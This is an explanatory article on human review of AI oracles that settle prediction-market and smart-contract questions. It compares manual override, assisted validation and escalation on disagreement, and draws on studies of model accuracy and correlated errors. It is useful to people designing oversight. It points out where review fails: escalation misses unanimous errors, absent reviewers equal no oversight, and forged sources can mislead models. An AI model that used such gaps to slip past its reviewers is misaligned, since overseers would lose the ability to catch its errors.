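# Human review of AI oracles: manual override, assisted validation and escalation on disagreement

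## AI oracles and the three points where people can review them

An AI oracle is a system of one or more AI models that answers a question about the world so that a contract, market or institution can act on the answer. The question might be whether a storm reached a given coast or whether a court approved a merger. The answer usually leads to a payment, such as when an insurer pays a claim or a prediction market (an exchange where people trade shares in the possible outcomes of an event) pays the holders of the winning share. Because the models make mistakes, designers often let people check the answer. A person may amend it before the system submits it, vote on it alongside the models, or decide only the questions on which the models do not agree. Writers on AI safety also use "oracle" for any AI that only answers questions, whether or not anything acts on its answers.

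### Why a contract cannot look things up

The narrower sense of "oracle" comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a record shared by many computers, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it, holding money and paying it out under fixed rules. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that every computer that validates the chain re-runs every transaction, and all of them must end up with the same record. If a contract could open a news site during this process, one computer might get the morning version of the page, another the corrected version, and a third an error message, and their records of who owns what would no longer match. A contract therefore works only with data already on the chain. An oracle is the person or system that puts outside data there.

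This brings back reliance on a trusted party, which blockchains exist to avoid. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) calls this contradiction the "oracle problem". A blockchain can guarantee that nobody altered an entry after it was recorded, but not that the entry was true. Proof of origin only partly helps. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website without showing that it rained in New York.

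Caldarelli argues that AI does not remove the problem, which he calls "inherently epistemological rather than purely technical", because a model depends on its inputs like any other oracle. Even a model that reads its sources perfectly will give the wrong answer if a forger plants a convincing press release on a ministry's website.

Engineers have a workable remedy for prices. Several computers fetch the price independently, from different sources if possible, and a rule discards the outliers and combines the rest. The result is sound as long as the share of dishonest computers stays below some limit, often a third. This works because many websites publish prices as numbers in a fixed format. No such feed exists for a question like "Did the two governments sign the trade agreement by Friday?" Negotiators may initial a text on Friday and hold the ceremony on Monday. One government may announce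 a deal that the other denies. Friday ends at different times in different time zones, and an interim deal may or may not count as "the trade agreement". Somebody has to read the documents and the market's rules, then decide whether the documents satisfy the rules.

In June 2026, a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran went into dispute because the contract required a "permanent" peace and an interim agreement might not qualify (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). More data about the event would not have settled what "permanent" meant.

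According to Allen and colleagues, most oracles in use relay clean, structured data and leave questions of this kind to people. AI oracles are attractive because language models can read the press releases and the rules. But the models get some questions wrong, more often messy ones than sports results, so it matters where in the process a person reviews their answers.

### A committee of AI agents, from query to payout

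Supra, a company that runs its own blockchain and supplies oracle services, published a detailed design for such a system in *Threshold AI Oracles* (2025). The paper includes the trade agreement as a worked example. The question in a prediction market is whether the parties will sign by a deadline, and the possible answers are signed, delayed and cancelled, which the contract stores as 1, 2 and 3. The query consists of this question and the rules for answering it.

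1. The market's contract submits the query and pays a fee. A set of "sentry nodes" checks that the request is genuine and paid for, signs it, splits it into sub-tasks and sends these to one or more committees.
2. Each committee consists of AI agents. An AI agent is one model, with its instructions and sources, that gives its own answer. The agents have different jobs: some check factual claims against structured databases, some look for inconsistencies and planted misinformation, some weigh context such as economic indicators. For the trade agreement they would read diplomatic press releases, government statements and the financial news.
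3. The agents exchange arguments in ordinary language, either in turn or all with all. One of them, which the system picks at random or by its track record, condenses the discussion into a proposed answer.
4. The agents vote to accept, reject or contest the proposal. It passes if it reaches the quorum, the number of matching votes or signatures needed for an answer to count. Two-thirds is one of the paper's examples. If the vote falls short, a different agent writes a new summary and the committee tries again, and a committee that stays deadlocked may hand the query to a larger committee or to people.
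5. The agents in the majority sign. They use a threshold signature, a single cryptographic signature that a group can make only when enough of its members take part: each agent holds a share of the key, and no agent can sign for the group alone. The contract can check the result in milliseconds.
6. A further component gathers the signed conclusions of the committees and, once enough of them agree, publishes the signed answer on the chain. The contract reads "1" and pays everyone who holds "signed".

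The published answer, called the resolution, settles the query and triggers the payment. Finality is the point after which nobody can change the resolution within the system.

The threshold signature proves that enough agents endorsed an answer and that nobody altered it on the way to the contract. It does not prove that the agents were right, just as the proof for the weather report showed where the data came from but not whether it was true.

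For numerical outputs, among which Supra counts the trade agreement, the system combines the agents' answers by taking the median of 2*f* + 1 submissions, where *f* is the number of faulty or malicious agents it has to withstand. With *f* = 2 there are five agents, and if the three honest ones all answer 1, the median is 1 whatever the other two submit. This works well for prices, but signed, delayed and cancelled are categories, and the median treats "delayed" as the midpoint between the other two. If two agents answer 1, two answer 3 and one answers 2, the median is 2, and the market pays out on "delayed", which only one of the five agents chose. A median also exists however badly the agents are split, so a system that relied on it alone would never register a disagreement. For people to step in when the agents disagree, the vote has to show the split, or the system needs a separate measure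 of how far apart the answers are.

This is a vendor's design on paper, and Supra reports no test results, such as accuracy figures, a trial of the committees on past questions or a comparison with human reviewers. There is also no public sign that the system is running. In its launch post of May 2025, Supra planned to introduce numerical answers first, then structured commands such as "adjust the payout", and finally contract code that the agents write themselves. A press release on The Defiant, a crypto news site, described the module as "coming soon to public testnet" (a trial network). The summary of a community call, dated January, still listed deployments under "coming soon" (Supra, 2026). The oracle section of Supra's developer documentation lists price feeds, indices and technical indicators, but no AI committee. Even if the system is not live, its design is useful here because it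 sets out three distinct points where people can review the oracle.

### Manual override, assisted validation and escalation

Appendix B.2 of the paper introduces each of the three modes in one sentence. In manual override, "designated individuals or decentralized autonomous organizations" may review and amend the AI output before it goes on the chain. (A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, governs itself through rules on a blockchain, usually by the votes of people who hold its tokens.) In assisted validation, which Supra calls "assisted review", human validators join the AI agents in the consensus process and count towards the quorum. In escalation, a query goes to an authorized review body if it ends in disagreement, ambiguity or a missed quorum. Supra has in mind subjective, ethically sensitive or politically contentious questions, such as whether a company behaved unethically.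 All three modes are optional because, according to the paper, human review adds delay.

In any of the modes, a reviewer is a person with the power to change, vote on or decide an answer, whether an employee, a juror or a token holder. Supra describes each mode in one sentence and does not say how long a reviewer may take, whether a person's vote weighs the same as an agent's, or what happens if no reviewer takes part. Four questions are enough to distinguish the modes. The answers in the table come from the appendix where possible and are otherwise inferred from the mechanism.

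| Mode | Who has the last word | When people act | What brings them in | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual override | The reviewer | After the AI answer, before submission | Nothing special: each answer under review passes by them | The AI answer goes out, or it waits, depending on the default |
| Assisted validation | The joint quorum of people and AI agents | While the answer is taking shape | Their seat in the quorum | The AI agents settle the query if they can fill the quorum alone; otherwise there is no answer |
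| Escalation | The AI agents if they agree, the reviewer if they do not | After the agents have failed to agree | A set trigger, such as a split vote | The query stays open, unless the rules supply a fallback |

The last column probably matters as much as the others, because two systems could both truthfully advertise human review of every answer and still differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. For manual override, Supra says reviewers "are permitted" to amend an answer, which suggests that the AI's answer goes out unless someone changes it. Under that default, having a reviewer who is asleep is the same as having no reviewer. Under the stricter default, where a person must approve each answer before it goes out, a sleeping reviewer freezes every payout on the platform.

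Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the answers of *n* AI agents, *a* their joint answer, *h* a human reviewer's judgement, and *r* the resolution.

- Manual override: *r* = *h*(*a*)
- Assisted validation: *r* = *Q*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *h*₁, …, *h*ₘ), where *Q* returns whichever answer reaches the quorum among all *n* + *m* votes
- Escalation: *r* = *a* if *s* ≥ *t*, and otherwise *r* = *h*, where *s* is the share of agents that back *a* and *t* is the threshold

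In the override formula, the human judgement is a function of the AI answer. The reviewer sees the answer "signed" before forming a view and may be inclined to leave it alone. In assisted validation, the human and AI votes are separate inputs, though how separate they are in practice depends on whether people vote before or after they see the agents' answers. In escalation, *h* appears on only one branch. If every agent gives the same wrong answer, *s* = 1, so the first branch applies at any threshold and no reviewer sees the query. Escalation on disagreement therefore cannot catch these unanimous errors, even at *t* = 1. Its advantage is coverage, the share of queries that the system settles without a person. Raising *t* sends more queries to people and lowers coverage.

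The trade agreement illustrates all three review points. On Friday evening, a ministry publishes a photograph of two negotiators initialling a text, but the market's rules require ministers' signatures. Four of five AI agents output "signed", while the fifth, which applies the rules more closely, outputs "delayed".

Under manual override, the reviewer receives the answer "signed", checks the rules, and can change it to "delayed" before the contract pays anyone. Under assisted validation, suppose two trade lawyers vote with the five agents and an answer needs two-thirds of the votes, or five out of seven. If both lawyers vote "delayed", "signed" has four votes and "delayed" has three, so the query remains unsettled. The lawyers have blocked the wrong answer but can't get the right one accepted. Under escalation with the same two-thirds threshold, four of the five agents are enough, and the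 contract pays the holders of "signed". If the designers had required unanimity, the one dissenting vote would have sent the query to a person. The same facts and the same five agents can therefore produce a corrected answer, a stalemate or a wrong payout, depending only on where people enter the process and what the threshold is.

Escalation can also be triggered when a model abstains, that is, declines to answer because it is too uncertain. Allen and colleagues describe a version in which people come in only in these cases. This can work with a single model, provided the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The committee version instead depends on the agents not all being wrong in the same way.

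### How an outsider's challenge differs

Much of the evidence on human review comes from Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain. It settles its markets in another way, using an optimistic oracle, which accepts an answer unless somebody objects. The oracle belongs to UMA, a protocol whose token holders act as the final judges. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes the steps.

Every market's rules specify the source of the outcome, the end date and how to treat edge cases. After the event, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. A two-hour challenge period follows, according to Polymarket's documentation, although Allen and colleagues describe UMA's window as 48 hours. If nobody objects, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone who objects posts a bond of the same size.

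The first dispute leads to a second proposal, which stands if nobody challenges it. If somebody does, people have 24 to 48 hours to debate and post evidence in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service. UMA's token holders then vote for about 48 hours. They can side with the proposer or the disputer, decide that the proposal came too early, or declare that neither outcome applies, in which case every share pays 50 cents. Resolving a market takes about two hours from the proposal if nobody disputes it and four to six days if somebody does.

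The bonds are meant to make careless proposals and disputes expensive. A disputer who wins the vote recovers the bond and gains $375, half of the proposer's bond, but one who loses forfeits the full $750. Considering the bond alone, a dispute that reaches the vote is worth making only for someone who puts the chance of winning above two-thirds. The calculation is different for people who also hold shares in the market, since a favourable resolution may be worth far more to them than the bond.

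These rules may change. Smith's *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (2026) reported in October that the company was testing a rebuilt architecture with "modular oracles". EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that a market on the wallets of Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator went to final review in December after two challenges to a proposed "Yes", so the path through two disputes still appeared to be in use then.

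An AI oracle can use this scheme, since the proposer can be a bot. Suppose that one proposes "signed" on Friday evening. A trader who has noticed that the negotiators only initialled the text can post a bond and stop the payout. As in escalation, people step in only when something triggers a review, but here the trigger is an observer willing to risk money rather than disagreement among the agents. An outsider can therefore stop a unanimous error, which escalation on disagreement would miss. But if nobody is watching during the two hours, a wrong answer stands even if the AI agents behind it were sharply divided, unless the bot's designers made it withhold its proposal in such cases.

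A challenge also differs from a manual override. In an override, a reviewer replaces the AI's answer before it is submitted. A challenge comes after the answer has been proposed, and it only reopens the question for others to decide. Challenging gives the challenger no vote in any quorum, so the challenger is not a reviewer in the sense of someone who can change, vote on or decide the answer. The UMA token holders are reviewers, but they receive the case only after two objections from outsiders, both of which may come from the same person.

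Supra's paper also describes a version of this, which the system "may incorporate". Any participant could dispute a signed output within a set window. A new committee of agents would then review the query, and agents that had backed a wrong answer would lose part of their deposits. A person can start the process, but other AI agents decide the outcome, so in this form it adds a second AI opinion rather than human review.

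People can also affect a result by changing the question. Polymarket can publish "additional context" when something unforeseen makes a market's rules unclear after trading has begun. The note must not alter the fundamental intent of the question, and UMA's voters are supposed to take it into account. If the platform announced on Saturday that initialling does not count as signing, it would in effect settle the trade-agreement market without formally deciding the outcome.

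Two other activities are often called human oversight but belong to none of the modes. In an after-the-fact audit, people examine resolutions that are already final. An auditor who finds that "signed" was wrong may get the agents retrained or their operators fined, which may improve later answers, but the holders of "delayed" have still lost their money. Monitoring without a decision happens earlier but changes even less. Supra plans performance telemetry and audit logs for its agents, and someone could follow both in real time, see the committee move towards the wrong answer on Friday evening, and have no way to stop it. This arrangement becomes a manual override if the operator gives that person a button that holds the answer back for correction, or a challenge if the person has to post a bond like everybody else.

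## How often AI oracles are wrong, and what their agreement shows

In published tests, the accuracy of AI oracles ranges from about 76% to 95%. Much of the spread comes from which questions the testers chose and which answers they left out of the count. Models also tend to get the same questions wrong, so a committee of them is less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Single models on Polymarket questions

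Chainlink, a large supplier of blockchain oracles, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,660 settled Polymarket markets. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a system that rewrote each question to spell out its dates, collected whole web pages through a search service, and had the model reason out an answer from those pages. The answers matched the markets' official outcomes 89.3% of the time. The rate was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics.

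Many of the errors involved time. The model failed to identify whether a page predated the event, and it did poorly on questions that required counting or ordering. One such question was whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, the kind of count that journalists seldom report.

The 89.3% figure probably overstates how well the system performs. Chainlink included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume, and events that draw that much money also get a lot of press coverage. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) adds that Chainlink did not exclude events the model might have remembered from its training data.

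The accuracy of UMA's own bot, OOTruthBot, is less clear. Kota gives roughly 90% in one chapter and 78% in another, while Allen and colleagues give 75%. Both of Kota's figures appear in the blog post *UMA's AI Experiment* (2025), where UMA claims "upwards of 90% accuracy" in the summary but reports about 78% across more than 3,000 markets in the text. The 78% figure counts every market, and accuracy rises to 95% when UMA leaves out those that resolved 50-50 or "too early".

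Four weeks later, UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) repeated both numbers but described the omitted cases differently, as "premature or low-confidence proposals". The difference matters to operators because they can see when the bot does not answer and send those markets to a person, but they cannot filter markets by a resolution that nobody knows yet. If the second description is right, and the bot got none of the omitted cases right, it answered about 82% of markets (0.78 ÷ 0.95) and was correct on 95% of those.

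The bot did best on sports and asset prices, with 99.3% accuracy, where it writes a short program that queries a data provider directly. Its accuracy was 72% on "mention markets", such as how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally, even excluding the "too early" cases, because it has to find a recording, get a usable transcript and count the mentions. UMA's first attempt, about a year earlier, was about 60% accurate overall.

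These scores all reflect human input as well as the bot's own work. In *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot*, UMA (2025) explains that the bot only shadowed human proposers and started on a market after a person had proposed an answer. The bot also rejected any answer if the Polymarket price implied at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. By that stage traders have often seen the result, so the price is a close guide to the correct answer.

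For comparison, UMA notes that 98.2% of human proposals go undisputed. That figure includes any wrong proposals that nobody disputed during the challenge period. Allen and colleagues treat it as the accuracy of human proposers and conclude that language models still make significantly more errors. Their conclusion was probably true of the models in these tests.

### Markets that people had disputed

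Disputed questions should be a harder test. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models with web search to settle 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed and then finally resolved. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the UMA result on 89.6% of the markets, Qwen Max on 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0%, GPT-4o on 78.4% and a search version of GPT-4o on 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of markets, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

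These are rates of agreement with UMA's token holders, who may be wrong. One disputed market was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, UMA's voters ruled "No", and many traders protested. A model that called the outfit a suit would be counted as wrong. A model with web search may also have seen reports of the ruling, despite the instruction in its prompt to use only information from before the vote.

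Wen and colleagues also tested whether models can predict which markets people will dispute. They gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% correct where guessing would give 50%, but it caught only a third of the disputed markets. GPT-4o scored 40%. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mainly from how events unfold, for example from conflicting reports or late confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules matters little. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that these models could not find a useful signal in the wording. Wording did matter in the $345 million dispute over peace with Iran, which was about the word "permanent" in the contract. Still, an operator could not have relied on any of the four models to predict disputes when a market opened.

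### Three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions

In a Yale thesis, Kota compared three models individually with their combined votes to find out what a committee adds. The questions came from KalshiBench, a collection drawn from Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market whose own staff settle its markets. Kota kept the 1,189 questions that closed in May 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the outcomes in training.

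For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date, and all three models received the same sources. Each model returned yes or no, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. Kota combined the answers both by simple majority and by a vote weighted by confidence. In a separate run, the models debated before the vote. Each received the reasoning of the other two, without names, and could revise its answer.

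The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and one from OpenAI. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano when describing the method but GPT-4o, a different model, in the results.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.24% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

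Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. The weighted vote beat the best single model by 1.01 percentage points, or 12 questions. Kota calls this gain significant but reports no test. A test of the weighted vote against the simple majority gives *p* = 0.07, so that difference could be due to chance.

Kota also lists 69.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 as the best earlier result on KalshiBench, but that figure measures forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked the models to predict events that happened after their training data ended, whereas Kota's models could read reports of what had happened.

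The weighted vote did well where single models did well, scoring 92.9% on sports and 93.3% on financial questions. It scored only 66.1% on cryptocurrency and 58.0% on questions about companies. In politics, the largest category, it beat the best single model by 3.2 percentage points. On elections it scored 91.3%, below the best single model's 95.0%, because the other two models sometimes outvoted the one that was right.

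Debate itself caused little of the fall to 76%, so the fall is not strong evidence against letting agents talk to each other, as Supra's would. Kota blames "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident but wrong argument leads a correct model to change its answer. But debate changed only 88 of the thesis's 3,567 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two answers cannot lower accuracy by almost seven points. Subtracting the revisions from the final scores shows that the three models were already at 75% to 76% before they saw each other's reasoning. Most of the fall must come from another difference between the runs, possibly the debate run's different opening prompt. The experiment does show that debate failed to help. On the 58 questions where the models first disagreed and then converged, they were right 57% of the time.

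### Why the vote gained so little

If the three models had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have gained far more than half a point. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each model is right with probability 0.82. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 ≈ 0.914

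Independent models would therefore have reached about 91%, but the actual figure was 82.93%. All three would have been wrong together on 0.18³ of the questions, or about seven of the 1,189, but in Kota's data this happened 114 times.

The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. Kota measured correlations of 0.53 between the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 between the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 between DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong, compared with 19% of all questions.

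Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert such overlap into a number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *c* is the average correlation between their errors. Kota's three correlations average 0.60, so the committee was worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4, independent votes.

In one of Kota's examples, three models were asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources they read mentioned it. Several listed other hosts, and all three models answered "no". This was a retrieval failure, and a fourth model reading the same sources would very likely have made the same mistake.

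The other question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was "yes". According to the sources, the House bill would cut about $625 billion and the Senate bill over $200 billion more than that, or at least $825 billion. All three models found these figures but answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota classes this as a shared bias, a tendency among the models to read the same evidence too cautiously. It could also count as a retrieval failure, since a report of the signing would have confirmed that the bill was law.

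Some of the correlation thus comes from the experiment's design. Giving every model the same sources is a sensible way to compare their reasoning, but one missing article then misleads all three. Agents that search separately might share fewer errors, but Kota's data cannot show how many fewer.

AI oracles would probably still share many of their errors, because models' errors overlap even when no search is involved. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority scored 72.0%, the best single model 71.8%, and a simulation of independent voters about 94%. Mixing suppliers barely helped. The two models with the most similar errors came from different suppliers, Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). With the same average correlation,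 even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

On legal questions, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best model scored 90.5% alone. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted those that were right. Chainlink, whose oracle networks combine answers from many computers, had already questioned whether consensus among models can remove biases from shared training data.

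### What a unanimous answer is worth

Agreement is still informative. Kota's models were right 88.3% of the time when they all agreed and 57.8% of the time when they split two to one. The table also divides the unanimous answers at an average model confidence of 0.91, the median over all questions. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Votes | Average confidence | Questions | Correct | Wrong answers |
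|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Higher | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous | Lower | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split 2–1 | Any | 211 | 57.82% | 89 |

Confidence made a large difference to accuracy when answers were unanimous, but no useful difference when they were split. Among split votes, the more confident were right 56.5% of the time and the less confident 58.2%. The first row covers 47% of all questions, and the first two rows together cover 82%.

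Of the majority vote's 203 errors, 114 were unanimous, so escalation on disagreement would have missed more than half of them.

Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no vote or other rule for choosing among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. For Kota's committee, β is 114 / 1,189, or 9.6%, so even a perfect rule for picking among the three answers would be right only 90.4% of the time. Chen also tested pools of up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a β of 5.2% on mathematics, 7.9% on code and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options. The mathematics figure is based on only 17 questions. On open-ended tasks the models' wrong answers may differ, which a vote would at least reveal, but on a yes-or-no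 market models that are all wrong always agree.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β. Suppose two committees each have three models, and each model is wrong on two of four questions. In the first committee, all three models are wrong on the first question, and each is also wrong alone on a different one of the remaining questions. In the second, no model is wrong on the first question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the remaining questions. Any two models in the same committee share exactly one error, so the correlations are identical in both committees, but only the first has a unanimous error. To find β, an operator has to grade a sample of past questions that includes questions on which the agents agreed.

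Asking one model many times is a cheaper way to get agreement, but it can be much less reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes a study in which 53 participants in a graduate course put hard multiple-choice science questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason step by step, 28% of the answers it gave that consistently were wrong. These questions are far harder than most market questions, but the results show that the same level of agreement can come with different levels of accuracy.

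Kota's 97.87% accuracy may not carry over to another oracle. Kota set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy, so it might separate right answers from wrong ones less well on new questions. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, 486 of which appear twice, so many of the results are not independent. With one question per market, the committee's accuracy was 81.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.9% to 84.6%. Kota treated Kalshi's own rulings as correct, so any mistakes by Kalshi's staff would count against a model that got the answer right. The models were also small or already ageing when Kota tested them.

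### Stronger models

The best evidence on stronger models comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro settle 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie when the agents disagreed. They disagreed on 131 questions, or 9%, whereas Kota's models had split on 18%.

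An expert forecaster then settled 100 of the questions, chosen at random, by hand, averaging 13 minutes each, and found four errors in the system's answers. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. This is much lower than Kota's 17%, but the questions were easier to settle. Other AI agents had screened more than 14,000 candidates and kept only those they rated unambiguous and almost certain to be resolvable. Real markets include many questions that such a filter would reject.

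*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across several large sets of models that the more accurate ones overlapped more in their mistakes. Bosse and colleagues saw that their Gemini agents shared a tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether a question's rules allowed the source. A question has to be annulled when the sources its rules allow never published the necessary data, but the Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any. All five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. The system annulled one of the three questions in the hand-checked sample that should have been annulled.

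## Manual override by people before an answer is submitted

Manual override is the most direct way to deal with unanimous errors, because a person sees every answer before it takes effect, whether or not the AI agents agreed. It improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Experiments on people who check AI advice suggest that they often accept wrong answers and often reject right ones. Rejecting right answers does more damage as the models improve.

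### Approving, amending and blocking

Once the agents have voted, the system sends the reviewer the proposed answer, the query's rules, the sources and the agents' reasoning. The reviewer can be one named person or a body such as a panel. In Supra's design, either a DAO appoints the reviewers or token holders elect them. The reviewer has until a deadline to approve, amend or block the answer.

A reviewer who can amend an answer has much more power than one who can only block it, because the first can decide who gets paid and the second can only delay the payment. In the trade-agreement market, a reviewer with the power to amend could change "signed" to "delayed", or to "cancelled", which no agent proposed.

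After a veto, somebody else still has to find the right answer. Sending the query back to the same agents with the same sources will often repeat the mistake, so a veto needs a follow-up such as a fresh search or a different committee.

### Who signs an amended answer

A digital signature covers one exact piece of data. Suppose the agents have signed the answer "1", meaning "signed", and the reviewer changes it to "2", meaning "delayed". The contract rejects the new answer because the signature doesn't match it, just as it would if a hacker had made the change. Somebody therefore has to sign the amended answer. Supra's one-sentence description leaves open who does this, and whether the review comes before or after the agents sign.

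The agents could sign again, this time for the reviewer's answer, but most of them have just voted for a different one. If the designers program them to sign whatever the reviewer decides, the threshold signature no longer shows that enough agents endorsed the answer. But if the agents can refuse, the reviewer has no real override. Holding the review before the first signature avoids a second round of signing, but the designers still have to choose whether the agents can refuse.

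Alternatively, the reviewer could sign with a separate key that the contract also accepts. The signature would then correctly identify who made the decision, but anyone who stole the key could settle queries as they liked. A contract could reduce this risk a little by requiring two signatures, the committee's on the original answer and the reviewer's on the final one. A thief would then have to wait for the committee to sign, and anyone could see what the reviewer had changed. Supra suggests that agents sign individually as well as jointly, which would preserve a record of how each one voted before the amendment.

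### When review makes answers more accurate

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right, *d* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, an answer is right either because it was right and the reviewer left it alone, or because it was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

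A reviewer who corrects half of all errors (*d* = 0.5) and makes 3% of right answers wrong (*f* = 0.03) would produce the following results for 1,000 queries.

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 24 | 87.6% |
| 90% | 50 | 27 | 92.3% |
| 95% | 25 | 28.5 | 94.7% |
| 99% | 5 | 29.7 | 96.5% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. At 99% there are only ten errors left to find, but 990 right answers to spoil.

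Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, that is, if (1 − *p*)*d* > *pf*. This reviewer is therefore useful as long as the AI is right less than *d* / (*d* + *f*) of the time, or 94.3%. If the AI were always right, the reviewer would still spoil 3% of its answers, leaving 97% right.

When an oracle is 99% accurate, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors improves accuracy only if they make fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is about one in 2,000.

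This reviewer would have raised the accuracy of Kota's majority vote from 82.9% to about 89%. The same reviewer would have slightly lowered the accuracy of the newer system that Bosse and colleagues tested, from an estimated 95.1% to 94.7%. Current systems may already be close to the point where reviewing every answer no longer improves accuracy, at least on carefully screened questions like theirs.

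The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they probably vary. On Kota's question about Glen Powell, a reviewer who read only the models' ten sources would have had no reason to change the models' wrong answer, while one who ran a new search might have found the right one. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although an operator may care far more about a mistake in a $345 million market than in a small one.

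The calculation changes if the reviewer can only block answers. Let *d* and *f* now be the shares of wrong and right answers that the reviewer blocks, with the same values as before. At an AI accuracy of 99%, the reviewer blocks about 35 of 1,000 answers, and 99.5% of those submitted are right. But about 30 of the 35 blocked answers were right, so their payouts are delayed unnecessarily. With a veto, a reviewer's false alarms cause delays instead of wrong payouts, provided that whoever takes over the blocked queries answers them correctly.

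### How well people check AI advice

The values 0.5 and 0.03 are only illustrations. Researchers have studied the two kinds of failure as automation bias and algorithm aversion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, which lowers *d*. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the advice is more reliable, and it raises *f*.

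In the experiment closest to settling a query, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts.

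This suggests that an oracle's reviewers may let more errors through if they must find the right answer than if they only have to block the wrong one. Requiring a written reason for changes but not for approvals also tempts reviewers to let errors through. Requiring a reason for both would even out the effort but slow down reviews.

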